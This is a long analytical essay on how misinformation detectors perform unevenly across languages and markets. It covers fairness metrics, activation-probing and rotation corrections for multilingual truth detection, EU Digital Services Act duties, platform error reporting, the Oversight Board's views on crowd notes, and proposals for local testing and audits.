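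A platform therefore has to choose which measure to equalize across countries. Equal false positive rates give honest publishers the same risk of being wrongly flagged, equal precision makes warning labels equally reliable for readers, and equal miss rates give audiences the same protection. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that equal precision and equal miss rates are possible together only if false positive rates differ. For penalties that cut a publisher's audience, applying the same false positive limit in every country seems easiest to defend, since an honest newspaper should not lose readers because other outlets in its country print hoaxes.

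An operator that limits false positives would also need to publish its miss rate. In an analysis of risk scores for defendants, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that making the predictions worse for black defendants would lower their false positive rate. False positive rates became equal across groups only when the scores for black defendants were barely better than random, with an AUROC of 0.57. An operator could likewise meet a 5% limit in country B by catching hardly any false news there.

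### Sending doubtful items to people

Letting the software abstain on hard cases usually raises its average accuracy. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstention can also widen the accuracy gaps between groups, but that it works well on models that are already equally accurate across groups.

Grimbly measured the share of African-language questions that seven models could answer alone, starting with those they were most confident about, without exceeding their English error rates. The average was only 7.6%. If confidence had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, the average would have been 50.8%, so the models' low accuracy accounts for about half of the shortfall from 100% and poor ranking for the rest.

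Recalibration, which adjusts the confidence figures so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, barely changed the result. It cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy in the African languages from 43 points to about 5, but it did not change how the answers ranked by confidence, and that ranking determines which ones a model can safely give. Confidence that the models stated in words ranked their answers less well in both English and the African languages, and in the African languages the ranking was little better than chance. The questions came from exams rather than news, but a platform that lets a chatbot decide when to call a reviewer would depend on the same ability to tell which answers are likely to be right.

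Poor ranking also wastes reviewers' time. On one of the services that Yao and colleagues tested, 32% of Swahili requests went to a person even though the software's answer was correct, compared with 22% in English. In the Somali news test, a newsroom receiving 1,000 articles a day would have to read 429 of them instead of 95. Reviewers are also scarcest in the regions where the most work would need review.

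*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) proposes another way to pick items for review, aimed at posts that mix languages. The software processes both the original post and a clean English version, and sends the post to a human reviewer if the two lead to different actions. The method was designed for content moderation in general. It doesn't depend on the software's own confidence estimate, but it would miss any error the software makes on both versions.

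Review protects an author only if the post keeps its audience while it waits. Facebook may lower a suspect post in the feed until a fact-checker has looked at it, so a long queue in Somali would keep Somali posts demoted for longer.

### Repairing the model from the inside

A language model's internal calculations may separate true claims from false ones better than its answers do. Ahmad and colleagues tested this with eight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and 1,500 short claims, half true and half false. Each claim appeared in identical form in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. They asked each model to answer TRUE or FALSE, and scored each claim by how much more probable TRUE was than FALSE as the model's answer.

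Every model had its highest average AUROC in English, with an overall lead of 0.046. The lead was 0.130 for Mistral-7B and 0.116 for Llama-3B, the two smallest models. Llama-3B's AUROC was 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic, so it scored a true Arabic claim above a false one only 52% of the time.

A model's activations are the thousands of numbers it computes for a text at each layer. The researchers trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to predict from these activations whether a claim was true. They used half of the claims for training and scored the probe on the other half. On Llama-3B's Arabic activations, its AUROC was 0.871. The activations therefore contained most of the information needed to separate true claims from false ones, but the model lost nearly all of it when it turned them into an answer.

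Part of the probe's advantage may come from its training on 750 labelled claims of the same kind, since it also beat the models' own answers in English, by an average of 0.066 in AUROC. In the other languages it beat them by 0.086. This difference of about 0.02 accounts for a little less than half of the gap between languages in the models' own answers. The rest remains with the probe, whose AUROC was 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages.

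Ahmad and colleagues propose that the activations for other languages carry the truth signal in a different direction from the one the model's final step uses. In their toy example, each activation has three numbers, and the final step uses only the first.

| Claim | English | Arabic | Arabic minus its average (5, 5, 0) | After a quarter-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 1, 0) | (4, 7, 0) | (−1, 2, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
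| True | (2, −1, 0) | (6, 7, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |
| False | (−2, 1, 0) | (4, 3, 0) | (−1, −2, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) |
| False | (−2, −1, 0) | (6, 3, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | (−2, −1, 0) |

In English, the first number is 2 for true claims and −2 for false ones, so the final step separates them perfectly. In Arabic, the first number is 4 or 6 for both kinds, so the final step does no better than chance. The second Arabic number is 7 for true claims and 3 for false ones, but the final step doesn't use it. Subtracting the Arabic average centres the four points on zero. A clockwise quarter-turn then moves the second number into first place, and every claim matches its English counterpart. The correction ends by adding the English average, which is zero here.

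The method, called RoSh for "rotation" and "shift", does the same with 3,072 to 8,192 numbers per claim. The researchers put the centred activations for 750 claims in the other language into a table A and those for the same claims in English into a table B. They then found the rotation R that brings A × R as close as possible to B. This requires no training, because a standard formula gives R as UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of AᵀB. They applied a shift and a rotation at up to three layers, chosen separately for each language, and did not change the model's weights.

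A rotation preserves the distances between points, so it can't add or remove information about which claims are true. Any improvement must come from putting the same information into a form the final step can use. The control tests support this reading. The average AUROC outside English was 0.820 without a correction and 0.853 with RoSh. It fell to 0.621 when the researchers matched each claim with the wrong English partner before computing the rotation, and to 0.786 when they let the formula stretch and squash the activations as well as rotate them.

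RoSh reduced the gap by 75% on average, from 0.046 to 0.011. Llama-3B's AUROC in Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841, and Mistral-7B's in Portuguese from 0.646 to 0.896. Other gains were small, such as DeepSeek-67B's in Arabic, from 0.642 to 0.658. Average accuracy outside English rose only from 72.7% to 75.7%, so the corrected models still got about a quarter of non-English claims wrong.

The test claims also differ from typical misinformation. Ahmad and colleagues describe them as a mixture of encyclopedic facts and news that fact-checkers had judged, but according to their own list, all 1,500 come from 18 fill-in templates, and nearly three-quarters concern twin cities, shared borders or official languages. A typical false claim is "Croatia shares border with Bulgaria". The internal signal may be much weaker for a new rumour that was not in the model's training data. None of the eight languages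 is low-resource. The method also needs the same claims in both languages, true-or-false labels for choosing the layers, and access to the model's internal calculations, which an operator that rents a closed model usually lacks.

Trieu and colleagues tried a related correction on low-resource languages, with much smaller gains. They used three small models that check a claim against a text and an image and answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". With English claims, the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-VL 4B, fell from 55% when the text was in English to 37% when it was in Tigrinya. Guessing gives 33%. Their method adds a fixed shift to the activations, without a rotation, and computes it from 372 translated examples. It raised average accuracy on texts in the four low-resource languages by 1.7 to 3.9 points, depending on the model, and added about a fifth to Qwen's running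 time.

The correction also made Qwen worse at recognising claims that lacked enough evidence when the evidence was in English or the other well-resourced languages, because the shift pushed borderline cases towards a definite verdict. For an operator that relies on abstention, the model would abstain less often in these cases. The size of the shift may be a more useful by-product, since it predicted almost exactly how badly Qwen did in each language. An operator could use it to find weak languages before collecting any true-or-false labels.

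### What software cannot supply

The corrections depend on the facts being available, either in the model's training text or in a document it can find. Claim matching depends on local fact-checks. *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims* (Ramponi, Rovera and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of searching for fact-checks across 47 languages, partly because some languages have so few. Better search can find a Portuguese fact-check for a Spanish post, but it can't find one that nobody has written, such as a check on whether a clinic in northern Ghana closed.

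Evening out errors also requires agreement on what an error is. If the labels come from Media Bias/Fact Check, an operator can set its thresholds so that equal shares of "reliable" news get flagged in Bangladesh and Canada, but an American website will have decided which newspapers are reliable in both countries. If one country's fact-checkers count satire as misinformation and another's don't, equal false positive rates would not mean that satire is treated the same way in both. Local annotators could decide these questions for their own country, but the platform would then have to accept a standard that varies between countries.

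The third thing missing is test data for each market. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), the latest in a series of shared tests for fact-checking software, offers two of its three tasks in Arabic, English, German, French and Spanish and leaves low-resource languages to future work. Vykopal and colleagues write that most studies of claim matching still concentrate on English and a few other well-resourced languages.

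Existing collections have especially few true items. The collection Shah used has no claims labelled "supported" in English, German, Greek or Romanian. An operator that wants to limit wrong flags needs a sample of ordinary true posts from each country, checked by local people.

That sample need not be large. A first round of 300 posts in each of the 60 or so languages in which Meta's fact-checking partners work would take about 18,000 judgments. Dialects and regular updates would add more. The work would be hardest in languages that no partner covers, because the platform would first have to find people to do it.

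## Who should answer for uneven error, and what do the rules require?

A company whose misinformation detector works tolerably well in English may want to use it on Kiswahili posts in Tanzania. It has to decide whether to turn the detector on before anyone has tested it there, whose judgment of what is false the detector should copy, and whether a high score can send a post to a reviewer, shrink its audience or remove it. It also has to decide who can object, and whether anyone outside the company will see how often the detector is wrong. Most countries leave these decisions largely to the company, but the European Union regulates several of them.

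### What EU law requires

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2022, and it is in force (EUR-Lex, 2026). It applies to platforms that serve people in the EU, wherever the company is based.

The DSA treats content as illegal only if it breaks another EU or national law, and most falsehoods break none. In the first half of 2025, national authorities sent Facebook 1,965 orders to act against illegal content, and Meta filed none of them under misinformation. Platforms therefore decide what counts as misinformation under their own terms, and EU law mostly regulates the procedure. In the EU, Meta leaves that decision to fact-checkers certified by one of two professional networks.

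Under the DSA, when a platform removes a post, lowers it in the feed or cuts off its income for breaking the rules, it must give the author a statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts, the rule, any use of software and how to object. This duty probably also applies when a platform lowers a post based only on a prediction while it waits for a fact-checker, because the DSA's definition of content moderation includes demotion. A platform could argue that this is ordinary ranking and needs no statement. Meta's report does not count these posts separately, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta sends their authors a statement.

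A crowd note that leaves a post's reach unchanged is probably not a restriction in this sense. If Meta replaced fact-checks with notes in Europe, authors would avoid the penalties but also lose the right to a statement of reasons.

Software may make the first moderation decision alone. *Statement of reason details*, an entry in the European Commission's public database of statements of reasons, records a misinformation decision in which TikTok used software both to find the post and to decide what to do about it. The published explanation repeats TikTok's general rule without identifying the false claim, so readers cannot check whether the decision was correct.

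Authors then have at least six months to complain, free of charge. The platform must have qualified staff supervise the decision and cannot leave it to software alone. Meta's median time to decide authors' complaints on Facebook and Instagram is 0.9 hours. That is quick enough to help a news publisher, but the figure covers every kind of complaint, and checking a disputed claim surely takes longer than checking a photograph for nudity.

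An author who loses can go to an independent dispute body, which charges users little or nothing. The body normally has 90 days to decide, which is a long time when a post is about current news. The platform pays the fees if it loses, but it does not have to follow the decision. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, had received nearly 10,000 disputes in more than 50 languages by its first report, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. Only about 3,300 were within its remit.

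News publishers have some extra protection. Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has required the largest platforms to give a recognised publisher their reasons, and 24 hours to reply, before restricting its content for breaking their terms. The act exempts measures platforms take to reduce risks under the DSA, which could cover much of their work on misinformation.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess, every year, the risks their services pose to free expression, media pluralism, elections and public health, taking account of "specific regional or linguistic aspects". They must make such an assessment before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks, too. This comes closest to a duty to test a detector locally before release, but a company can decide that a new classifier for Slovak is unlikely to have a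 critical impact. Possible remedies include testing and adapting algorithms. Fines for breaking the DSA can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Erdocia and Walsh point out that no rule directly requires platforms to correct the imbalance between languages. They report that one major video platform has more than 15,000 English-language moderators, fewer than ten for some official EU languages, and none for Irish.

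### What platforms count as an error

The EU's Digital Services Act requires all platforms except small ones to publish "indicators of accuracy" and a possible rate of error for their automated moderation. The largest must break these figures down by official EU language, but the act does not define what counts as an error.

Meta's automation overturn rate is the share of posts removed by its software that it later restored. For Facebook and Instagram together, the rate was 4.1% in the first half of 2025. The 24 language figures for Facebook alone are all higher, ranging from 5.9% to 24.7%, so the two measures must cover different material and neither can substitute for the other.

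Suppose the software removes 10,000 posts in each of two languages, and 1,000 of the removals in each are wrong. If users contest 60% of the wrong removals in one language and 10% in the other, and Meta restores every contested post, the overturn rates are 6% and 1%, even though 10% of removals were wrong in both languages. A company could also lower its overturn rate by making appeals harder. Meta calls the rate only approximately right, because the company restores some posts that its software removed correctly and never restores some that the software removed wrongly. The rate also leaves out harmful posts that the software missed.

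A more basic problem for misinformation is that the rate covers only removals, so it excludes Facebook's more than seven million automated restrictions on fact-checked posts. Meta does publish complaints about reduced reach, which allow a rough comparison with other kinds of content.

| Why Facebook reduced a post's reach (EU, first half of 2025) | Posts restricted | Complaints, as a share of restrictions | Complaints that succeeded | Restrictions lifted |
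|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checked misinformation | 8,982,386 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 496,991 | 17.4% | 56.3% | 9.8% |
| Violent and graphic content | 284,781 | 16.8% | 58.8% | 9.9% |
| Drugs | 167,246 | 17.8% | 51.8% | 9.2% |
| Hateful conduct | 48,115 | 19.8% | 45.8% | 9.1% |

Meta lifted restrictions on fact-checked misinformation about one-hundredth as often as it lifted the other restrictions. One explanation is that a fact-checker had judged the original claim, whereas software made nearly all the other decisions. Another is that many of the restricted posts shared somebody else's article, so the people who posted them had little reason to complain. The table's figures can't distinguish between these explanations and aren't broken down by language.

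Meta also regularly audits random samples of its software's decisions, a way to measure error without depending on complaints, but the report doesn't give the results. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* introduced a worldwide figure for "enforcement precision", the share of its enforcement that was correct. That figure can hide poor precision in a small market.

TikTok's accuracy figure for the second half of 2025 is not comparable to Meta's, because it is based on confirmed decisions, while Meta's is based on restored posts. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, software acted on 93.8% of the content that broke the rules, and TikTok confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as accurate. If both percentages apply to the 112 million removals in TikTok's report, software wrongly removed about 2.5 million items in six months.

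The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* has required platforms to collect their data in a common format since July 2025, and the first reports in that format were due in early 2026. Common tables will make the figures easier to find, but comparing them still requires companies to measure error in the same way.

Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years across every kind of rule, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These reversals show that the right to complain has practical value, though a rising total could mean either more mistakes or better appeals.

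Shopifreaks (2026), an e-commerce newsletter, reports that Meta cut its EU moderation staff from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900, in line with a plan to shift work to AI. Error rates by language therefore matter more, because fewer people will be available to notice mistakes.

### The Code of Conduct on Disinformation

The EU also has a code on disinformation, which platforms first signed in 2018 and the EU strengthened in 2022. In February 2025 the Commission and national regulators endorsed it as a code of conduct under the DSA. Amarasinghe and colleagues explain that joining remains voluntary, but regulators can treat a platform's compliance as evidence that it is reducing risks. TikTok has run its work on the code through its DSA compliance programme since July 2025.

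The code defines disinformation as verifiably false or misleading information that someone spreads for money or to deceive, and that may cause public harm. A detector built for the code's purposes that uses only a post's text cannot determine why someone posted it, so it will flag people who are honestly mistaken along with people who are lying.

Signatories to the code can choose their commitments. TikTok did not sign up to a measure that would give recognised independent auditors access to its services and data, partly so they could judge how well it enforces its disinformation policies. In its report for the second half of 2025, Meta (2026) reserves the right to adjust its practices and names the introduction of Community Notes as a possible reason. X withdrew from the code in 2023, although the DSA still binds it. The yearly audits under the DSA check the commitments a platform has made,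 so they stop covering any commitment it drops.

### Who lies outside these duties

An Irish speaker in Galway has all the rights in the EU's Digital Services Act, and Facebook must publish an error figure for Irish. An Arabic speaker in Marseille can demand reasons and complain, but Facebook need not publish an error figure for Arabic or Catalan because neither is an official EU language. An Arabic speaker in Tunis, a Kiswahili speaker in Mombasa and a Hindi speaker in Lucknow have none of these rights. Sharing a language with Europeans does not help either, because Facebook's 15.7% overturn rate for French comes from its EU report and does not measure its errors in Dakar.

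Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* lists the reports the company publishes under the laws of particular places, including the EU, India, Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan, Türkiye and Texas. No African or Arab country has an entry. Meta could give everyone the rights that Europeans have under the DSA, but no one outside the EU could sue it under the DSA for declining to.

India's Information Technology Rules of 2021 require a large platform that removes a post on its own initiative to tell the author why and allow a challenge. Since 2022, users have also been able to appeal to committees appointed by the central government, whose orders bind the platform. This is stronger than the EU's system, where the decisions of dispute bodies are not binding, but it gives the government a role in disputes about posts that criticise it. The rules also call for periodic reviews of the accuracy,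 fairness and bias of automated tools that look for sexual abuse or for copies of material the platform has already removed. A detector that predicts falsehood is largely outside this duty. Meta's monthly reports for India count complaints and enforcement, and the rules do not require error rates by language.

In 2023 the Indian government amended the rules to let its own fact-checking unit identify false information about the central government's business. Platforms that left such posts up would have risked losing their legal protection from liability for what users write. The comedian Kunal Kamra and several media organisations challenged the amendment, and the Bombay High Court struck it down in September 2024. Under that rule, a detector with equal error rates across Indian languages could still have silenced critics, because the government would have supplied the labels.

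Brazil gives judges much of the power to decide what platforms must remove. The Superior Electoral Court's Resolution 23,714 of 2022 gave platforms two hours to comply with court orders to remove election disinformation, and let the court's president extend a decision to identical posts. Extending decisions this way works like automated claim matching, and can spread a mistaken verdict just as quickly. Resolution 23,732 of 2024 requires platforms to act against plainly false claims that could damage an election. In June 2025 the Supreme Court widened platforms' liability for illegal posts, and required them to publish annual reports and provide a fair procedure.

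The Brazilian arrangement has a better claim to legitimacy than a government fact-checking unit, because judges are independent of the president and litigants can appeal. But the electoral court also runs the elections it protects, so critics of the voting system may have to argue their case before the institution they are criticizing. Short deadlines also encourage platforms to remove true posts rather than risk a penalty for leaving up false ones.

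Governments can also require automatic blocking on a large scale. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, Meta restricted more than 27 million items under local law in the second half of 2025, and automated blocks in Indonesia drove the trend. The figure does not measure misinformation, but it shows that a platform can easily apply one country's rules in that country alone.

### What Meta's Oversight Board has said

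Meta created and funds the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation. Meta must carry out the Board's decisions on individual posts but can reject its policy recommendations. Users anywhere can appeal to the Board, so it is one of the few ways someone in Mombasa can challenge a moderation decision.

Two of the Oversight Board's early cases directly concern automation. In 2020 Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post about breast cancer symptoms because it failed to recognise the Portuguese words for "breast cancer" on the image. In 2021 the Board asked the company to tell users when software had made a decision, audit a representative sample of automated removals, and publish the share of automated removals it reversed under each rule. Meta's EU report mentions regular audits of random samples but still does not break down the overturn rate by rule.

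In the other case, Meta had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of forbidden images, and its software then removed every copy it found. The Board noted in its 2022 decision that 215 users had appealed and 98% had won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case. Wrong matches between fact-checks and posts could persist in the same way if the people who maintain the database don't learn of successful appeals. The Board asked Meta to publish error rates for its image banks, broken down by policy.

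In March 2026, the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* addressed Meta's question about which countries to leave out when expanding crowd notes beyond the United States. The Board thought notes could help free expression but seriously doubted that they could deal with harmful misinformation, because so few appear and they appear so late. It advised Meta to leave out, at least at first, countries with repressive governments, continuing conflicts, organised disinformation networks or persistent obstacles to internet access. It also advised Meta to wait in countries where it could not get enough contributors in each of the main languages.

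The Board also questioned the assumption that people disagree along one line. X's software reduces disagreement to a single scale, and Meta gave the Board no reason to think its own software was different. A country's main political division might be between left and right while its violence follows ethnic lines. Left-wing and right-wing members of the ethnic majority could then agree on a misleading note about the minority, and the software would treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy. An American test would be unlikely to reveal this problem.

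For its opinion, the Board saw only confidential summary figures, so it could not assess how well Meta's notes work. It made no formal recommendation on whether Meta should keep its fact-checkers, because Meta had not asked. The Board received 23 public comments and counted none as coming from sub-Saharan Africa.

Meta replied in June. In its *Community Notes PAO* (2026), Meta said it was implementing the main recommendation "in part", would consider the Board's criteria, and would keep the Board informed about expansion. The Board had asked more specifically for a report every six months showing how Meta applied the criteria to each country. Meta left the format and substance of its reporting for later discussion. Three months after the reply, it began testing notes in sixteen Latin American countries.

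The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, or EFCSN (2026), read the opinion as supporting a mixed system in which crowd notes supplement professional fact-checks. Its members earn money from Meta's programme, so they have an interest in the outcome, but independent evidence supports their main worry. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* cites a study by the think tank Demos, which found that notes on X failed to curb the false information that fuelled the British riots of 2024. This happened in English, the language in which notes have the most contributors.

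### Should software judge truth at all?

Some critics think that even an accurate detector would be unacceptable. Emma Llansó (2020) makes this argument in *No amount of "AI" in content moderation will solve filtering's prior-restraint problem*. A prior restraint stops speech before anyone has shown that it is unlawful, and such restraints face particular suspicion under human rights law. A filter inspects everybody's speech, and the people it blocks must then prove that they should have been allowed to speak. Better software would block fewer people by mistake, but everyone's speech would still have to pass through the filter first.

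This argument is strongest against software that blocks posts at upload, especially when a government requires the blocking. The DSA forbids governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor everything users post. The argument is much weaker against software that only suggests posts to a fact-checker, since the post stays up and keeps its readers. Lowering a post's reach based only on a prediction is an intermediate case, because the post is published but may lose most of its audience during the hours when the news matters.

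Switching detectors off would also do harm, mainly to people who have little other protection. A platform that kept its English detectors and withdrew the rest would leave Tamil or Kiswahili readers with more false posts, and local fact-checkers with fewer leads. Most Tamil and Kiswahili speakers in the CDT survey worried about misinformation. The best reply to Llansó is that an unfiltered feed is not neutral either, because the platform's ranking still determines which falsehoods spread. This justifies using software to find posts, but not letting untested software penalise them.

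The American government objects to foreign rules on moderation. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned large technology companies that censoring Americans to satisfy a foreign government could break American consumer law. The objection is strongest on practical grounds, because Meta applies one set of Community Standards worldwide, so a change made to satisfy the European Union can alter what Americans see. A law that specified which claims platforms must treat as false would make this problem acute.

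The DSA's duties to give reasons, hear complaints and publish error rates don't tell a platform which posts to restrict, so giving a user in Spain an explanation doesn't reduce the reach of an American's post. The duty to reduce risks to "civic discourse" is more open to the objection that the DSA restricts speech outside Europe, because a cautious company might meet it by restricting more lawful speech. Platforms can limit this effect by applying each country's rules only in that country, as Meta does in Indonesia, though this makes it easier for repressive governments to get what they ask for.

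There is a similar tension over who decides what is false. Local people know the dialect, the politicians and the jokes, and can tell satire from fraud. But the local decision-maker can be an independent newsroom or a government ministry, and India's amendment shows how a government might use the power. A single global standard can protect an exiled newspaper from its home government, but it may carry the assumptions of the country that wrote it, as BSR found with Meta's use of American terrorist lists. It seems best for independent local fact-checkers to judge the facts, while the rights to reasons, appeal and human review are the same everywhere. This fails where no independent fact-checkers can work safely, and in those places a platform has little basis for penalising anyone over a disputed fact.

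### Testing before release

A platform could commit to using a detector in a market only after testing it there. Meta already has most of the procedure. Before launching new software, the company runs it without letting it act, records what it would have done, and has people check the results against current posts. This commitment would extend the test to each language and country and require the platform to publish the results.

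Suppose a detector may wrongly flag at most 5% of true posts. Local fact-checkers collect 400 true posts from many different authors, and the company runs the detector on them. If it flags 12 or fewer, the company can be about 95% confident that the real rate is below 5%. A detector whose real rate is 3% would pass only a little more than half the time, so a company with a reasonably good detector would want a larger sample. The company should also test false posts, because a detector that flags nothing would pass easily. It should repeat the test when new kinds of publisher appear, since Verhoeven and colleagues found that unfamiliar classes of publishers were particularly hard for their detector. They also cite earlier studies in which performance fell on later news.

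A company can obey the rule by never testing in small markets and offering them nothing. A graduated rule would reduce this danger. An untested detector could send posts to human reviewers, but its flags could not reduce a post's reach or count against an account. The company could then collect test data from the reviewers' decisions and a random sample of posts the software had not flagged. Because only tested software could act alone, the company would have a reason to pay for reviewers. But reviewers cost money in every market, and the company could still decide that moderating posts in Quechua isn't worth the expense unless a law or a contract with fact-checkers obliged it to stay.

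### Publishing error rates by market

Article 42 of the DSA already requires the largest platforms to publish accuracy figures for every official EU language, so the cost and difficulty cannot be prohibitive. Erdocia and Walsh want regulators to go further by having platforms report moderation performance, staffing and outcomes by language, and by treating persistent failure to moderate unofficial languages as a systemic risk.

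To be useful for misinformation, the figures would have to come from random samples rather than appeals, include posts whose reach was reduced, and separate misinformation from spam and nudity. Reviewing 400 flagged posts in each of 24 languages would take 9,600 judgments per report, which is little work for a company that restricts nine million posts in six months. The figures would also need to separate Tunisia from Egypt for Arabic and Brazil from Portugal for Portuguese.

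Companies may object that publishing error rates helps people evade detection, but an error rate reveals much less than a threshold or a list of signals would, and the DSA already lets platforms withhold parts of their audit and risk reports for security reasons. A more serious objection is that publication encourages a company to improve only the published number, so it would have to publish its rates of both missed falsehoods and wrong flags.

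### Who checks the figures

The largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty, and the platform has a month to respond to any criticism. KPMG (2026) compares these audits and finds that results have steadily improved but that moderation and transparency reporting remain weak points.

An audit can confirm that a company complies with the law without testing its software. The law requires Meta to publish an indicator of accuracy, and Meta publishes the overturn rate. An auditor could confirm that the rate is calculated correctly without asking whether it measures error. Regulators could fix this by requiring auditors to draw their own sample of decisions and have local fact-checkers judge them again. The auditors would need staff who read languages such as Maltese and Slovak, and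 some independence from the company that pays them.

Outside researchers could do the same work without the commercial relationship. Article 40 of the DSA lets regulators order the largest platforms to give approved researchers data for studying risks in the EU. Regulators can also require a company to explain how an algorithm works and how the company tested it. But when Amarasinghe and colleagues collected posts for their study in spring 2025, partly through formal requests under the DSA, only LinkedIn supplied random samples. Detailed rules on researchers' access took effect that October, and in December the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

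A researcher in Nairobi who wants to study Kiswahili posts in Kenya has no equivalent right, because Article 40 covers only risks in the EU. Audits there depend on the company's consent, as BSR's audit of Meta did. Fact-checking organisations outside Europe might be able to negotiate contracts that require Meta to share the scores and outcomes for posts in their own languages, but the 2026 contracts reportedly came with less money, which weakens their bargaining position.
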